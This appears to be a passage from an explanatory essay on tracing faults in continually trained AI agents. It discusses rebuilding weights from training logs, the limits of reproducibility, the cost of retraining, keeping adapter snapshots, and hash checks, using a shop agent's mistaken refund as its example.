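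With a complete log, the engineer can learn more about the origin of a fault from a continually trained system than from an ordinary one. The engineer could rebuild the weights after every update and sample 100 new responses to Marta's email from each version. If the refund rate was 3 per cent after update 10 and 41 per cent after update 11, the engineer would then read the examples in update 11. Perhaps an employee had approved several refunds that day on the basis of a phone call. Repeating the update without those examples would test whether they caused the increase.

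### Rebuilding lost weights

Rebuilding works only if the replayed training gives the same weights as the original. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, writes that the weights depend on the code, the data, the settings, the software versions, the hardware, and the random numbers the program drew. Those numbers can depend on how a cluster of machines divided the work, so a seed may not be enough to reproduce them. Hatta notes that even a developer who publishes all of these can't guarantee that someone else will get identical weights.

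Rounding errors do more lasting damage in training than in ordinary use. When a model generates text, a tiny error usually has no effect on the output unless two tokens are nearly tied, but in training it changes the weights and so affects every later update.

Researchers disagree about how serious an obstacle this is. Hatta cites the US Software Engineering Institute, which considers the problem overstated because engineers can control the seeds and prevent operations from running in an unpredictable order. He also describes work by Chen and colleagues, who recorded the random choices in training, patched the sources of variation in the arithmetic, and reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. However, the guidance for PyTorch, a widely used training program, generally does not guarantee identical results across different types of processor. For large language models, the cost of retraining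 is another barrier.

That cost makes rebuilding a poor substitute for an archive. Take a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and assume that one GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour. Repeating the training would take

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million GPU-hours,

or about $208 million. Keeping three copies of the weights for ten years costs a tiny fraction of that.

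Even a small update can be impossible to repeat exactly if some of its training data is gone. This would happen if the shop erased a customer's emails at her request and one of them had been used in update 9. The shop can avoid this problem by saving the result of each update as well as the recipe. Suppose it trains only an adapter with 50 million weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. At 2 bytes per weight, the adapter takes up 100 megabytes, so 24 copies a day come to 2.4 gigabytes, or 876 gigabytes a year. The engineer can then load the fifteenth copy without repeating any training. However, the adapter may retain traces of the erased email, so the shop would have to consider whether it may keep those copies.

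If the shop has only daily snapshots and a log, it can check the rebuilt weights by continuing the replay to the next midnight and comparing the hash of the final weights with that of the snapshot saved that night. If the hashes match, the replay almost certainly passed through the same states in between, including the one that issued the refund. If they differ, the engineer can still sample new replies to Marta's email from the snapshots on either side of the incident. If the mistake appears in 40 per cent of replies from the earlier snapshot and 43 per cent from the later one, a similar rate at 3.20 p.m. is plausible, although an update could have changed the behaviour and a later one changed it back. If the rates are 5 and 41 per cent, the engineer can't tell from the snapshots alone whether the agent was already prone to the mistake when it answered her.
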